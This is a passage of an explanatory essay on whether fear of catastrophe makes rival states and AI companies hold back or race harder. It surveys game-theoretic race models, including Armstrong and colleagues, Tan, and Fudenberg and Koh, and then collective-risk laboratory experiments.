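# Does awareness of catastrophic stakes make rival organizations cooperate or race harder?

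## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Rivals sometimes compete for something that could also cause a disaster, as when two countries build nuclear weapons, two laboratories work on the same dangerous virus, or several companies try to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Each stands to gain by getting ahead, but trying to get ahead may raise the chance of a disaster that would hurt them all. Economists and political scientists have argued since the 1950s about whether rivals who understand this will hold back together or race harder, and AI researchers have recently joined the debate.

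Awareness of catastrophic stakes means a decision-maker's belief that some course of action could cause an enormous loss, with a probability worth acting on. The belief drives behavior even if it is mistaken. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) make this point about states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, noting that states act on the cost they perceive. The loss may be a shared loss, which hits every rival whoever caused it, or a private loss, which hits only the actor who took the risk. Decision-makers weigh the possible loss against the prize, which is what the first or leading rival gains and the others do not.

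### Two predictions

The physicist Max Tegmark made one of the strongest cases for restraint in *The Hopium Wars*, an October 2024 essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people. Tegmark distinguished an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one crosses the finish line. He argued that a government that understood AGI as a suicide race would stop its own companies from building it, even without a treaty. It would do so out of self-interest, just as governments already set safety standards for drugs and aircraft. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, a 2026 commentary, makes a milder version of the case, listing the ozone layer, infectious disease, climate change and nuclear proliferation as shared threats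 that hostile states found ways to tackle.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best reply in 2024. He argued that a government that takes AGI seriously enough to fear it will also see that economic and military predominance is at stake, and that a lag of a few months could become permanent. This is a better argument than the usual complaint about short-sighted politicians, because it applies even to politicians who see the situation clearly. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Aschenbrenner's passage and disputes it.

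*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the conclusion of the argument for racing but lists four premises the argument needs: AGI is feasible soon, sole control of it would let its owner dominate everyone else, a country's security depends on who that owner is, and somebody else is racing or soon will be. People who fear disaster often rely on the last premise. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going."

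Both predictions can come from people at the same company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on two OpenAI researchers who signed the same petition for slower AI development in July 2026. Leo Gao called for coordination to slow the race. Alex Zhao compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

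The disagreement is partly about which catastrophe people have in mind. Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes the American advocates of a crash program for the hydrogen bomb: "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." They feared defeat by a rival, and more fear of that means more haste. Nathan Sears (2023), whose work the post *Against Aschenbrenner* draws on, argued that twentieth-century governments failed to remove existential threats because the view of them as dangers to the nation prevailed over the view of them as dangers to humanity. Cases of frightened people racing are therefore evidence against the restraint prediction only if those people feared a loss that they and their rivals would share.

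### Four beliefs under one name

Even a person who has the shared loss in mind may believe several different things about it:

1. how bad the disaster would be;
2. how likely it is;
3. whether one's own restraint would make it less likely;
4. whether the rivals believe the same, and everyone knows that they do.

Public warnings nearly always describe how bad a catastrophe would be and how likely it is. But someone who is sure that a technology will kill millions can still see no reason to stop working on it if they expect a rival to finish it anyway. Evidence that stopping would help might change that person's mind, but more alarming estimates won't.

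What rivals know about each other matters just as much. Two leaders who privately dread the outcome will still behave like fanatics if each thinks the other is one. They lack what game theorists call common knowledge, in which everyone believes something, knows that the others believe it, knows that they know this, and so on. In the RAND study *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) conclude that incentives will keep favoring speed until countries base their coordination on common knowledge of the global risks.

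### The standard games

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the pro-racing view with a game in which each side gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and the side that held back gets 0. Racing earns a side 4 points instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 2 points each, when they could have had 3. A promise doesn't help if the two meet only once, since breaking it earns more points even when the other side keeps its word. Jervis notes that cooperation becomes possible if they expect to keep meeting indefinitely, because cheating now can hurt them later.

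The stag hunt comes from Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag, but one who runs off after a rabbit eats a little and leaves the rest with nothing. Applied to rival organizations, this means each side does best by matching what the other does, whether that is restraint or racing. All of them prefer mutual restraint, but they may fail to reach it because each needs to trust the others. Voicing doubts about the group can make things worse, because it gives the other hunters a reason to doubt the one who spoke.

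Preemption means acting first because one expects the rival to act if one waits. The economist Thomas Schelling described an armed householder who comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar (quoted by the economist Rajiv Sethi in *reciprocal fear and castle doctrine*, 2012). Both would rather the burglar left. But the burglar may think the householder wants to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar wants to, and so on. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether calculation alone could lead two perfectly rational players to attack, as each one's fear increased the other's.

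A security dilemma arises when one side's precautions look like threats to the other. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also seize Germany's colonies and strangle its trade. When Germany built a fleet of its own, the British foreign secretary thought it could open the way for the German army to conquer Britain. Jervis thinks the British were partly right, since the German fleet was directed against Britain, but they overlooked how threatening their own fleet looked to Germany.

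### A worked illustration

This invented example illustrates how the size of a loss changes the game. Two rivals each choose to race or wait. If only one races, it earns 10 and the other earns 0. If both race, they earn 5 each, and if both wait, they earn 6 each. In a disaster, each side loses L, whoever caused it. The probability of disaster is 0 if neither races, 0.20 if one does, and 0.25 if both do. Each side's payoff is its earnings minus the probability of disaster times L.

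| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 6 | 0 − 0.20L |
| Race | 10 − 0.20L | 5 − 0.25L |

Three values of L give three different games.

| L | Against a rival who waits | Against a rival who races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | race 8, wait 6 | race 2.5, wait −2 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 50 | race 0, wait 6 | race −7.5, wait −10 | stag hunt |
| 150 | race −20, wait 6 | race −32.5, wait −30 | waiting is always best |

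At L = 10, racing is best whatever the rival does, although both sides would prefer the 6 each gets if both wait to the 2.5 each gets if both race. At L = 50, the best reply is to copy the rival. At L = 150, waiting is best even for a side that is certain its rival will race. The best reply to a waiting rival switches from racing to waiting at L = 20, where a lone racer's payoff falls to 6. The best reply to a racing rival switches to waiting at L = 100, where the extra 0.05 of risk from a second racer adds an expected loss of 5, equal to what that racer earns.

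Between those two points, restraint depends on trust, though perhaps less of it than one might expect. At L = 50, a side should wait if it thinks its rival is more than about 29 percent likely to wait. Below L = 20, more fear has no effect. For example, a campaign that convinced both rivals to raise their estimate of the loss from 5 to 15 would not change what they did.

If the probability of disaster is instead 0.20 whether one side races or both do, then against a racer, racing yields 5 − 0.20L and waiting yields −0.20L. Racing is better by 5 however large L is, so the stag hunt never becomes a game in which waiting is always best. Conitzer (2026), a computer scientist, illustrates this case in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, an essay on AI systems that build better AI systems. Two neighbors who like candles share a duplex that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the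 other adds no further risk by lighting some too, and so might as well. Conitzer finds it crazy to end up in this situation, and suspects that people drift into it through habits formed when the candles were small. He also doubts that the real risk from AI is quite so independent of the number of racers.

A larger loss still helps in the duplex, because each side needs less trust in the other to hold back. With both probabilities at 0.20, a side should wait at L = 50 if it gives its rival at least a 45 percent chance of waiting, and at L = 150 if it gives at least a 16 percent chance. The LessWrong post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes a similar assumption and draws the hopeful conclusion that a treaty strictly speaking needs no enforcement once each side is sure the other will hold back. That is correct, but most of the difficulty is in getting each side to be sure.

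The example can also express Aschenbrenner's objection. Suppose the discovery that raises L from 10 to 50 also raises a lone racer's earnings from 10 to 20. Racing against a rival who waits now yields 20 − 10 = 10, which is more than 6, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Both sides still race, though they are far more frightened than before. Whether fear restrains them depends on how fast their estimate of the loss grows compared with their estimate of the prize.

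In another variant, which matters for nuclear crises, disaster can happen only when both sides press on. If L is large enough, this is the game of Chicken, in which each side wants to press on while the other gives way. Jervis warned that making a breakdown more harmful generally favors cooperation, but past a certain point it gives each side a reason to look reckless, so that the other will back down for fear of the shared loss.

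More detailed models of such races are similarly divided. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), slow development is the only stable outcome when danger is very high, while in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a bigger catastrophe does not deter anyone. Two-by-two tables can show a historian which beliefs to look for, but they leave out time, third parties and half-measures. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article in the *American Political Science Review*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict.

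### Restraint, racing and mere talk

Restraint means giving up speed, scale or an option that the actor could have had, and losing something by doing so. A company that holds back a finished product for safety while a rival sells one is showing restraint, but a laboratory that pauses experiments it had no money to run is not. Racing means speeding up or cutting safety to be ahead of a rival. The motive is part of the definition, since a firm may also grow fast because customers keep paying. Speeches, open letters and pledges that can be broken without consequence count only as talk.

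Talk is weak evidence even of belief. Jervis observed that a state wanting its rival to cooperate should exaggerate what it would suffer in a deadlock and play down what it would gain by cheating. A government that is afraid and one that is only pretending will therefore say the same things. Roussel and colleagues treat open letters and opinion polls as signs that a stable halt to the most advanced AI is becoming more plausible. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed one such statement in 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Signing required very little of them, and all three companies went on building AI.

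Testing the claim against a historical case requires establishing what the rivals believed, what they then did, and whether the belief caused the action. Private papers are better evidence of belief than public statements. Causation is harder to establish, but the evidence for it is stronger if behavior changed soon after the belief did, if actors with similar incentives but different fears behaved differently, or if an actor held back when every other motive favored racing.

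Even so, there are only a handful of cases, and they are not independent, because people in the later ones had studied the earlier ones. In 2017, for example, AI researchers met at Asilomar, the Californian conference center where biologists had debated gene splicing in 1975.

Organizations may also support a slowdown for reasons other than fear of catastrophe. A laggard has reason to want the leader to slow down. A leader may like rules that keep newcomers out, and critics suspect this motive behind the AI slowdown proposals that Fudenberg and Koh discuss. Racing is also hard to interpret. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that people can race in earnest when going fast is not clearly in their own interest, so their haste does not prove that the prize was real. A fierce race may itself frighten people, in which case fear and racing would appear together even if the fear slowed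 everyone down a little.

The last difficulty, survivorship bias, has no remedy. A true catastrophe would leave no one to record it, so the historical record includes only races that somebody survived. Among those, a reckless race that ended safely by luck looks the same afterward as one that was never dangerous.

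## Mathematical models of a race in which a disaster would hit everyone

The chance of disaster was fixed in the two-by-two game in the previous section, but in most formal models of races it depends on how careful the rivals are or how fast they go.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that most later papers cite. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, and if the AI doesn't work, everyone suffers a disaster. Teams may also care who wins, and the model calls the strength of this preference enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad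 as a disaster, and at 0 it does not mind who succeeds.

Each team cuts its safety precautions a little to improve its chance of winning, and the others respond in kind, until no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. Greater enmity between teams makes the equilibrium more dangerous, and adding more teams usually does too.

Surprisingly, knowing more about teams' capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if both know both. A leader who can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. A team that doesn't know any team's capability has less reason to do so, because at μ = 2 cutting safety only slightly improves its odds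 of winning.

In this model, enmity measures how bad losing to a rival would be as a fraction of how bad a disaster would be, so a worse disaster means lower enmity. If both teams come to believe that the gap between success and disaster is twice as large as they thought, and their other beliefs stay the same, enmity falls from 1 to 0.5. The risk of disaster when each team knows both teams' capabilities then falls from 42 percent to 23 percent. Fear of disaster makes the teams more careful because the winner can make a disaster less likely by taking more care.

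### How the size of the disaster cancels out

David Tan, a finance researcher, reaches a very different result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two players are close to having AGI, and one of them will deploy it first. The model needs five quantities:

- V, the value of AGI if it works;
- I, the cost of deploying it;
- π, the probability that it is safe;
- S, the share of the value that goes to the player who comes second;
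- D, the loss that each player suffers in a disaster.

The expected payoffs from leading and following are

Lead = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follow = SπV − (1 − π)D

The follower saves the cost of deployment but faces the same expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D. When one subtracts the second line from the first, that loss disappears:

Lead − Follow = (1 − 2S)πV − I

A player would therefore rather lead than follow once V exceeds

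V_P = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

This formula does not include D, so doubling the number of deaths that both players expect would not change the trigger for deployment.

The trigger is a different thing from the value at which deployment is worthwhile in its own right. To find that, one sets the leader's payoff to zero, which gives

V_S = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

This threshold does rise with D. If the winner takes everything (S = 0), the deployment cost is 1 and the AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, the thresholds are as follows.

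| | D = 10 | D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading beats following (V_P) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Deploying is worthwhile for the leader (V_S) | 3.75 | 26.25 |
| Width of the gap (V_S − V_P) | 2.5 | 25 |
| Deploying is worthwhile for both players together | 6.25 | 51.25 |

Tan calls the gap between V_P and V_S the "suicide region". (The paper subtracts the thresholds in the opposite order, but its argument requires the order used here.) Suppose AGI is worth 2. At D = 10, leading yields −1.4 and following yields −2. At D = 100, leading yields −19.4 and following yields −20. Both players expect a loss in each case, but leading is still better than following by 0.6.

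The players' trigger for deploying stays at 1.25 as D grows, so the widening gap doesn't mean they are keener to deploy. The same behavior looks worse because a larger D makes the expected loss very large at some values of V where they deploy.

The bottom row of the table is for a planner who cares about both players and so counts D twice. Even a leader who refused to deploy at an expected loss to itself would deploy too early by the planner's standard.

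Tan infers that a "warning shot", meaning a smaller AI disaster that leads everyone to raise their estimate of D, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. For example, governments could make the leader post a deposit and forfeit it for deploying AGI without a safety certificate. Only the leader risks the deposit, so it doesn't cancel out as D does. The deposit would have to equal 2D to raise the trigger to the planner's threshold, and Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe. Smaller deposits would still raise the trigger somewhat.

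The other way is to share the prize. If the follower gets 40 percent of the value, the trigger at D = 10 rises from 1.25 to 6.25, the level the planner wants. At D = 100, the follower must get about 49 percent for the trigger to reach the planner's level. With an even split, neither player gains by leading. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adapts the model of Armstrong and colleagues to study such an arrangement, in which companies promise in advance to share very large profits from AI.

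### The saviour premium

The cancellation depends on both players being equally safe. Suppose instead that a player believes its own AGI would be safe with probability π_self and its rival's with the lower probability π_rival. Following now exposes it to the rival's greater risk. With S = 0, the difference becomes

Lead − Follow = π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

The last term, which Tan calls the saviour premium, is the extra reason to go first that comes from believing one's rival is less careful. It grows in proportion to D. If a player rates its own safety at 0.80 and its rival's at 0.75, the premium is 0.5 at D = 10, and the trigger falls from 1.25 to 0.625. At D = 100 the premium is 5 and the trigger is −5, so the player would deploy first even if a working AGI lost money.

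A player that believes it is safer than its rival races harder as its fear of disaster grows. A small difference in perceived safety is enough if the feared disaster is large. Both players can believe they are the safer one, although at most one can be right. A warning shot that increased their fear would then speed up the race.

Under the same formula, a player who thought its rival was safer would be more restrained. If the probabilities are reversed, so that the player assigns 0.75 to itself and 0.80 to its rival, the trigger rises to 2 at D = 10 and 8 at D = 100. Presumably few people who have chosen to run an AI company believe that a rival is safer.

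A weakness of the argument is that it takes the date of deployment as given. Tan assumes that safety improves with time spent on research, according to π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time and λ the speed of learning. If π has reached 0.80 after some period, it would reach 0.96 after twice as long. At D = 100, the expected loss would drop from 20 to 4. Two players who both waited would gain far more from this than the 0.6 that one of them gains by leading when AGI is worth 2. But the comparison between leading and following leaves out the option of waiting together. The formulas also use static payoffs at the moment of deployment, so the changes in AGI's value over time that the paper describes have no effect on the thresholds.

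### A race in which firms can slow down

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose their speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, as safety research and institutions improve. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. The hazard rate depends on how far the leading firm is above the threshold, not on the follower's position.

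A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and fall as its rival's capability grows, at a smaller rate β. In the simplest case, pacing means that both firms move at speed g along the threshold, where they are safe.

The rising hazard is hard to compare with other quantities, so the paper converts it into an effective hazard, the constant rate at which a race from the threshold would be worth the same to the firms as it is under the rising hazard. Two cutoffs then determine which outcomes are possible.

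Profits grow at the rate α − β if both firms race, but at only g(α − β) if both pace. Racing together gives them extra growth of (1 − g)(α − β) but exposes them to the hazard. When the effective hazard is below this extra growth, racing is worth more to them than permanent safety, and there is no equilibrium in which they pace forever starting from a tie on the threshold.

A firm that is slightly ahead, on the threshold, may face a rival that will race whatever happens. If the firm slows to speed g, it gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. When the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, slowing down is worthwhile even if the rival will never reciprocate. In that case, it can't be an equilibrium for both firms always to race, because whichever firm got ahead would slow down for a while.

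With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The table shows a case from each region, with a discount rate of 3 and payoffs per unit of initial profit.

| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | racing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | pacing |

The middle row resembles a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that a firm with a small lead would get 0.3448 by racing from the start, and 0.3396 by slowing down until its rival caught up, if the rival then kept racing. Losing about 1.5 percent of its value is enough to deter a firm from slowing down if it expects nothing in return. Firms can sustain pacing in this region if each threatens to race forever should the other stop pacing.

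As in the two-by-two game, more alarm changes nothing while both firms' estimates of the danger stay below the lower cutoff.

These illustrative figures are extreme. If the unit of time is a year, a hazard of 0.5 means a 39 percent chance of disaster within the year, and the profits of two racing firms nearly triple annually. If profits responded a tenth as strongly to capability, the cutoffs would be 0.05 and 0.10. The danger needed to restrain a firm therefore depends on how quickly its profits are growing. Aschenbrenner's argument likewise depended on how the potential loss compared with the prize. Faster safety research also lowers the cutoffs, because a firm that keeps to the threshold then gives up less growth. With g = 0.9 and the original values of α and β, the cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.2.

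Alarm can also come too late to stop a race. Capabilities already above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause, so firms that stop still bear the risk, and give up growth, until safety catches up. With a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold and the other numbers as before, two tied firms that are fully aware of the danger keep racing unless safety would catch up within about 0.12 units of time, or six weeks if the unit is a year.

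### Why the two results differ

Both results follow from their assumptions, and a small change to Tan's formula shows where the assumptions part. Let q be the probability of disaster if a player holds back. With S = 0 as before,

Lead − Follow = πV − I − (1 − π − q)D

The effect of D depends on whether holding back makes a disaster less likely. The next table gives the trigger for deployment when π = 0.80 and I = 1, so the player's own deployment carries a risk of 0.20.

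| Risk if the player holds back (q) | Trigger at D = 10 | Trigger at D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.75 | 26.25 |
| 0.15 | 1.875 | 7.5 |
| 0.20 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | −5 |

Tan compares leading with following when someone is certain to deploy an equally risky AGI. This is the q = 0.20 row, the only one in which D has no effect. The saviour premium comes from believing that q is 0.25. At q = 0, nobody deploys if the player holds back, so a greater disaster strongly deters the player from deploying. Tan illustrates this with a nuclear standoff, in which a side that doesn't strike first survives, so a more destructive war raises the threshold for starting one.

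In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader can lower q. The hazard depends on the most advanced firm, so a pause by that firm lowers the risk directly, at least until the rival catches up. The rival may then pause as well. But if two firms are level and one will race regardless, a pause by the other doesn't reduce the hazard, which agrees with Tan's model.

The two papers also vary different parts of awareness. Tan changes how bad the disaster is, while Fudenberg and Koh change how likely it is. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm loses only its own future profits, but they note that firms could pace more easily if they also cared about the harm to everyone else. The size of the disaster would then matter in their model too, for the same reason as in most rows of the table.

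So the dispute over AI is largely about facts that mathematical models can't establish: how far ahead the leading company is, whether a pause there would delay dangerous AI or merely change who builds it, and how its rivals would respond.

Abraham and colleagues use a much simpler game and reach a result closer to Fudenberg and Koh's. Two countries each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risks. Exactly one of them will build AGI. AGI built under the accelerated strategy is riskier, so a country's own choice affects the danger. While the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived harm from that danger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Once the perceived harm exceeds the advantage, the game becomes a coordination game like the stag hunt.

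Tan replies that this describes countries that have yet to start racing, whereas the cancellation applies to a race already under way. The reply is fair but incomplete, because the cancellation also requires that the rival's deployment be settled, and participants can still change their speed years into a race.

Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries perceive the same benefits and risks, which leaves out the case of an alarmed country facing a complacent one. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, extends a series of race games to include existential risk that accumulates over time, and finds that such risk could create conditions for cooperation.

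### What each firm can see

An agreement to pace is harder to keep when firms can hide their progress. AI companies have internal models that are more capable than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this in a version where a new model earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only after a fixed delay.

A firm that has promised to move at speed g can secretly move at full speed until its rival notices. By then, it has a lead of (1 − g) times the delay in detection. The rival can start racing too, but it can't undo the lead, and the cheat earns higher profits until disaster strikes. Cheating therefore becomes more attractive as the delay gets longer.

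The firms can tolerate a longer delay when the danger is greater. With the numbers used above and a constant hazard of 0.6, pacing survives a delay of up to 0.09 units of time, or about one month if the unit is a year. At a hazard of 0.9, the limit is 0.61, or about seven months. At 1.0 or above, pacing can survive any delay, because a firm would rather stay on the threshold even if it could speed up unseen.

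As a remedy, Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outsiders see internal progress before release, for example by having evaluators from METR, an organization that tests AI models, work inside the companies. This openness makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two firms that both expect a race will still race, whatever the delay.

The apparent conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous comes from comparing two kinds of information. In their model, teams learn how capable a rival is, which gives them a reason to cut corners when the rival is close in capability. Firms that are pacing instead need to learn whether a rival is keeping its word.

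*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can stop developing but can never restart. The risk ends once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the profits from further development, both stop in finite time. A higher hazard brings forward both the earliest and the latest point at which the frontier can stop advancing.

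If news that one firm has stopped takes too long to reach the other, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. The delay may have to be very long, however. In the main numerical example, a disaster would come after one unit of time on average, yet perpetual racing is an equilibrium only if the news takes more than 15 units on average. At that limit, a firm that stops alone has about a 6 percent chance that its rival hears before a disaster. It is still willing to stop because a safe future is worth more than eight times as much as the race. If the hazard doubles, the limit rises to 35 units, so here too greater danger makes stopping easier to sustain.

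In a version of the model with distrust, each firm suspects that its rival may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are rational. At an intermediate level of trust, stopping immediately and racing forever are both possible. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

When firms distrust each other, faster news can either help or hinder cooperation. Suppose that both firms plan to stop on the same day. If news travels quickly, each loses little by continuing until it sees whether the other has stopped. If both do this, neither stops. In the example, a firm that gives its rival about an 8 percent chance of being rational will join a simultaneous stop if the average delay in news is somewhat longer than 2.3 units of time, but not if it is slightly shorter. Cooperation becomes possible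 again only when the delay falls below about 0.56 units, because a firm can then stop first without losing much while it waits for its rival to notice. Partial improvements in monitoring may therefore make cooperation less likely.

Tan expects monitoring to fail at a different stage, when the leader is close to deploying AGI. A leader that can verify that its rival is years from deployment can be careful, because nobody is about to overtake it. But a laggard that sees the leader is nearly ready may rush out an unsafe system in self-defense. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with a share of the prize for whoever comes second.

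### The number of firms

Most of these models have two players, which fits a race between the United States and China better than one among AI companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) allows more than two firms. In its model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

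There is also a critical number of firms above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the firm that reaches it. Firms race even then. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she works, that a catastrophe caused by someone else would hit a firm even if it had left the market, so the firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

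This is close to Tan's suicide region, but here it appears only when enough firms are competing. That makes sense because a firm that holds back can reduce the overall danger a good deal when it has only one or two rivals, but very little when it has many. Merging firms or limiting entry may therefore reduce the danger more than another warning would, though it would also concentrate a great deal of power.

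The effect of extra resources on the risk of catastrophe changes at the same critical number of firms. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but in a market with few firms it can also reduce the risk, because developers put some of the extra into safety. Taxing or rationing computing power in such a market could therefore be a mistake.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes gain from a credible commitment to go more slowly, because its rivals respond by slowing down too. Companies usually fear that a rival would instead use the opportunity to pull ahead. Firms in the model have a selfish reason to want the government to provide that commitment, because common rules relieve the pressure on each of them to sacrifice safety. A chief executive who asks for regulation while spending billions on the race may therefore be sincere.

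Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms deploy AI too early when being first is valuable, especially if their technologies are similar. But competition can also lead a firm to wait, so that it can learn from a rival's risky experiment without taking that risk itself. This delay looks like caution to outsiders, even though the firm is relying on a rival to act recklessly.

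## Experiments in which a group must pay together to avoid a loss

Models of races assume that the players calculate correctly. Researchers study how people actually behave under the threat of a shared loss with a laboratory exercise called the collective-risk game. Each player receives some money and decides, usually over several rounds, how much of it to pay into a common account. If the account falls short of a target at the end, everyone probably loses whatever they have left, including those who paid the most. If it reaches the target, the players keep what they didn't pay. Paying is a form of restraint because it costs the player money and protects the whole group.

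The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). They put students in groups of six and gave each €40. In each of ten rounds, every player could pay €0, €2 or €4, without talking to the others. To avoid the risk of loss, a group had to pay a total of €120, an average of €20 per player. Ten groups played at each of three probabilities of loss.

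| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | Average left per player if nobody pays | Left per player if each pays €20 | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50 percent | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10 percent | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

Groups cooperated more when the danger was greater, as the restraint prediction implies. But the two lower rows are weak evidence of a failure to cooperate, because meeting the target would have left each member €16 poorer on average at 10 percent and no better off at 50 percent. The top row is harder to explain, because half the groups failed even though every player stood to gain €16 from success.

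The economist Scott Barrett points out in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013) that paying €20 makes sense only for a player who expects the others to pay too, so the game is a coordination problem like the stag hunt. He thinks the reason the groups failed was almost surely that the students couldn't communicate, let alone sign a treaty.

Barrett also works out what a treaty would do. Suppose all six players sign and one then pulls out. The other five can cut their total payment to €84. The sixth must then either pay the missing €36 or pay nothing and have a 10 percent chance of keeping €40. Both options are worth €4, compared with €20 inside the treaty, so nobody leaves. This assumes that the five can commit before the sixth chooses, which he justifies by the legal custom that treaties bind those who sign them.

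### Promises and unequal wealth

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, ran 40 groups of six students with the same €120 target and a 50 percent chance of loss if they missed it. A computer made everyone's payments for the first three rounds. In the equal groups it took €2 per round from each player. In the unequal groups it took €4 per round from three players and nothing from the other three, so the "poor" had €28 left and the "rich" had €40 when they began choosing their own payments. Players in half the groups could also make non-binding pledges, after the third and seventh rounds, about how much they intended to pay.

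| | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth | 5 of 10 groups succeeded | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal wealth | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Pledges seem to have helped, especially where wealth was unequal. But with only ten groups per condition, chance alone would produce an increase from two to six successes about 8 or 9 percent of the time. The students mostly kept their word. After the second round of pledges, groups with equal wealth promised an average of €29.60 for the last three rounds and paid €30.

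Inequality is an obstacle because the poor players gain nothing from an equal split of the remaining payments. It would leave them with €14, the same as their average outcome if nobody paid any more. In the groups that succeeded, the rich paid more than an equal share of the remaining payments, so that rich and poor each paid about €20 over the whole game. In the groups that failed, the rich paid €12.83 on average and the poor paid €18.17.

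The rich players' first free move predicted the outcome well. They paid €3.17 on average in groups that went on to succeed and €2.06 in groups that failed. Tavoni and colleagues conclude that early leadership by rich countries is decisive for the climate. The comparison doesn't quite establish that, because generous people may pay early and also help their groups succeed in other ways. In a questionnaire afterward, 90 percent of the poor players but only 62 percent of the rich agreed that the rich should pay more.

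In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), groups did better when players could share their mood and expectations. The messages helped cooperative players persevere when the account was falling behind, but had no effect on genuine free riders.

Malthouse and colleagues (2026), in *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations*, let players pay for a public solution that protected everyone from the loss or a private one that protected only themselves. Players with larger endowments contributed proportionally less to the public solution, and inequality grew in every country. Poorer players often ended up with no protection. Rich players who can buy private protection may fear the disaster as much as everyone else, but they no longer need the group to avoid it. Early contributions again helped groups succeed, as did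 players' willingness to contribute if others did.

### A threshold that nobody can locate

In all the games with a common target described so far, the players knew exactly how much they had to pay. People facing a real danger rarely know where the limit is. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, separated uncertainty about the limit from uncertainty about how bad the loss would be.

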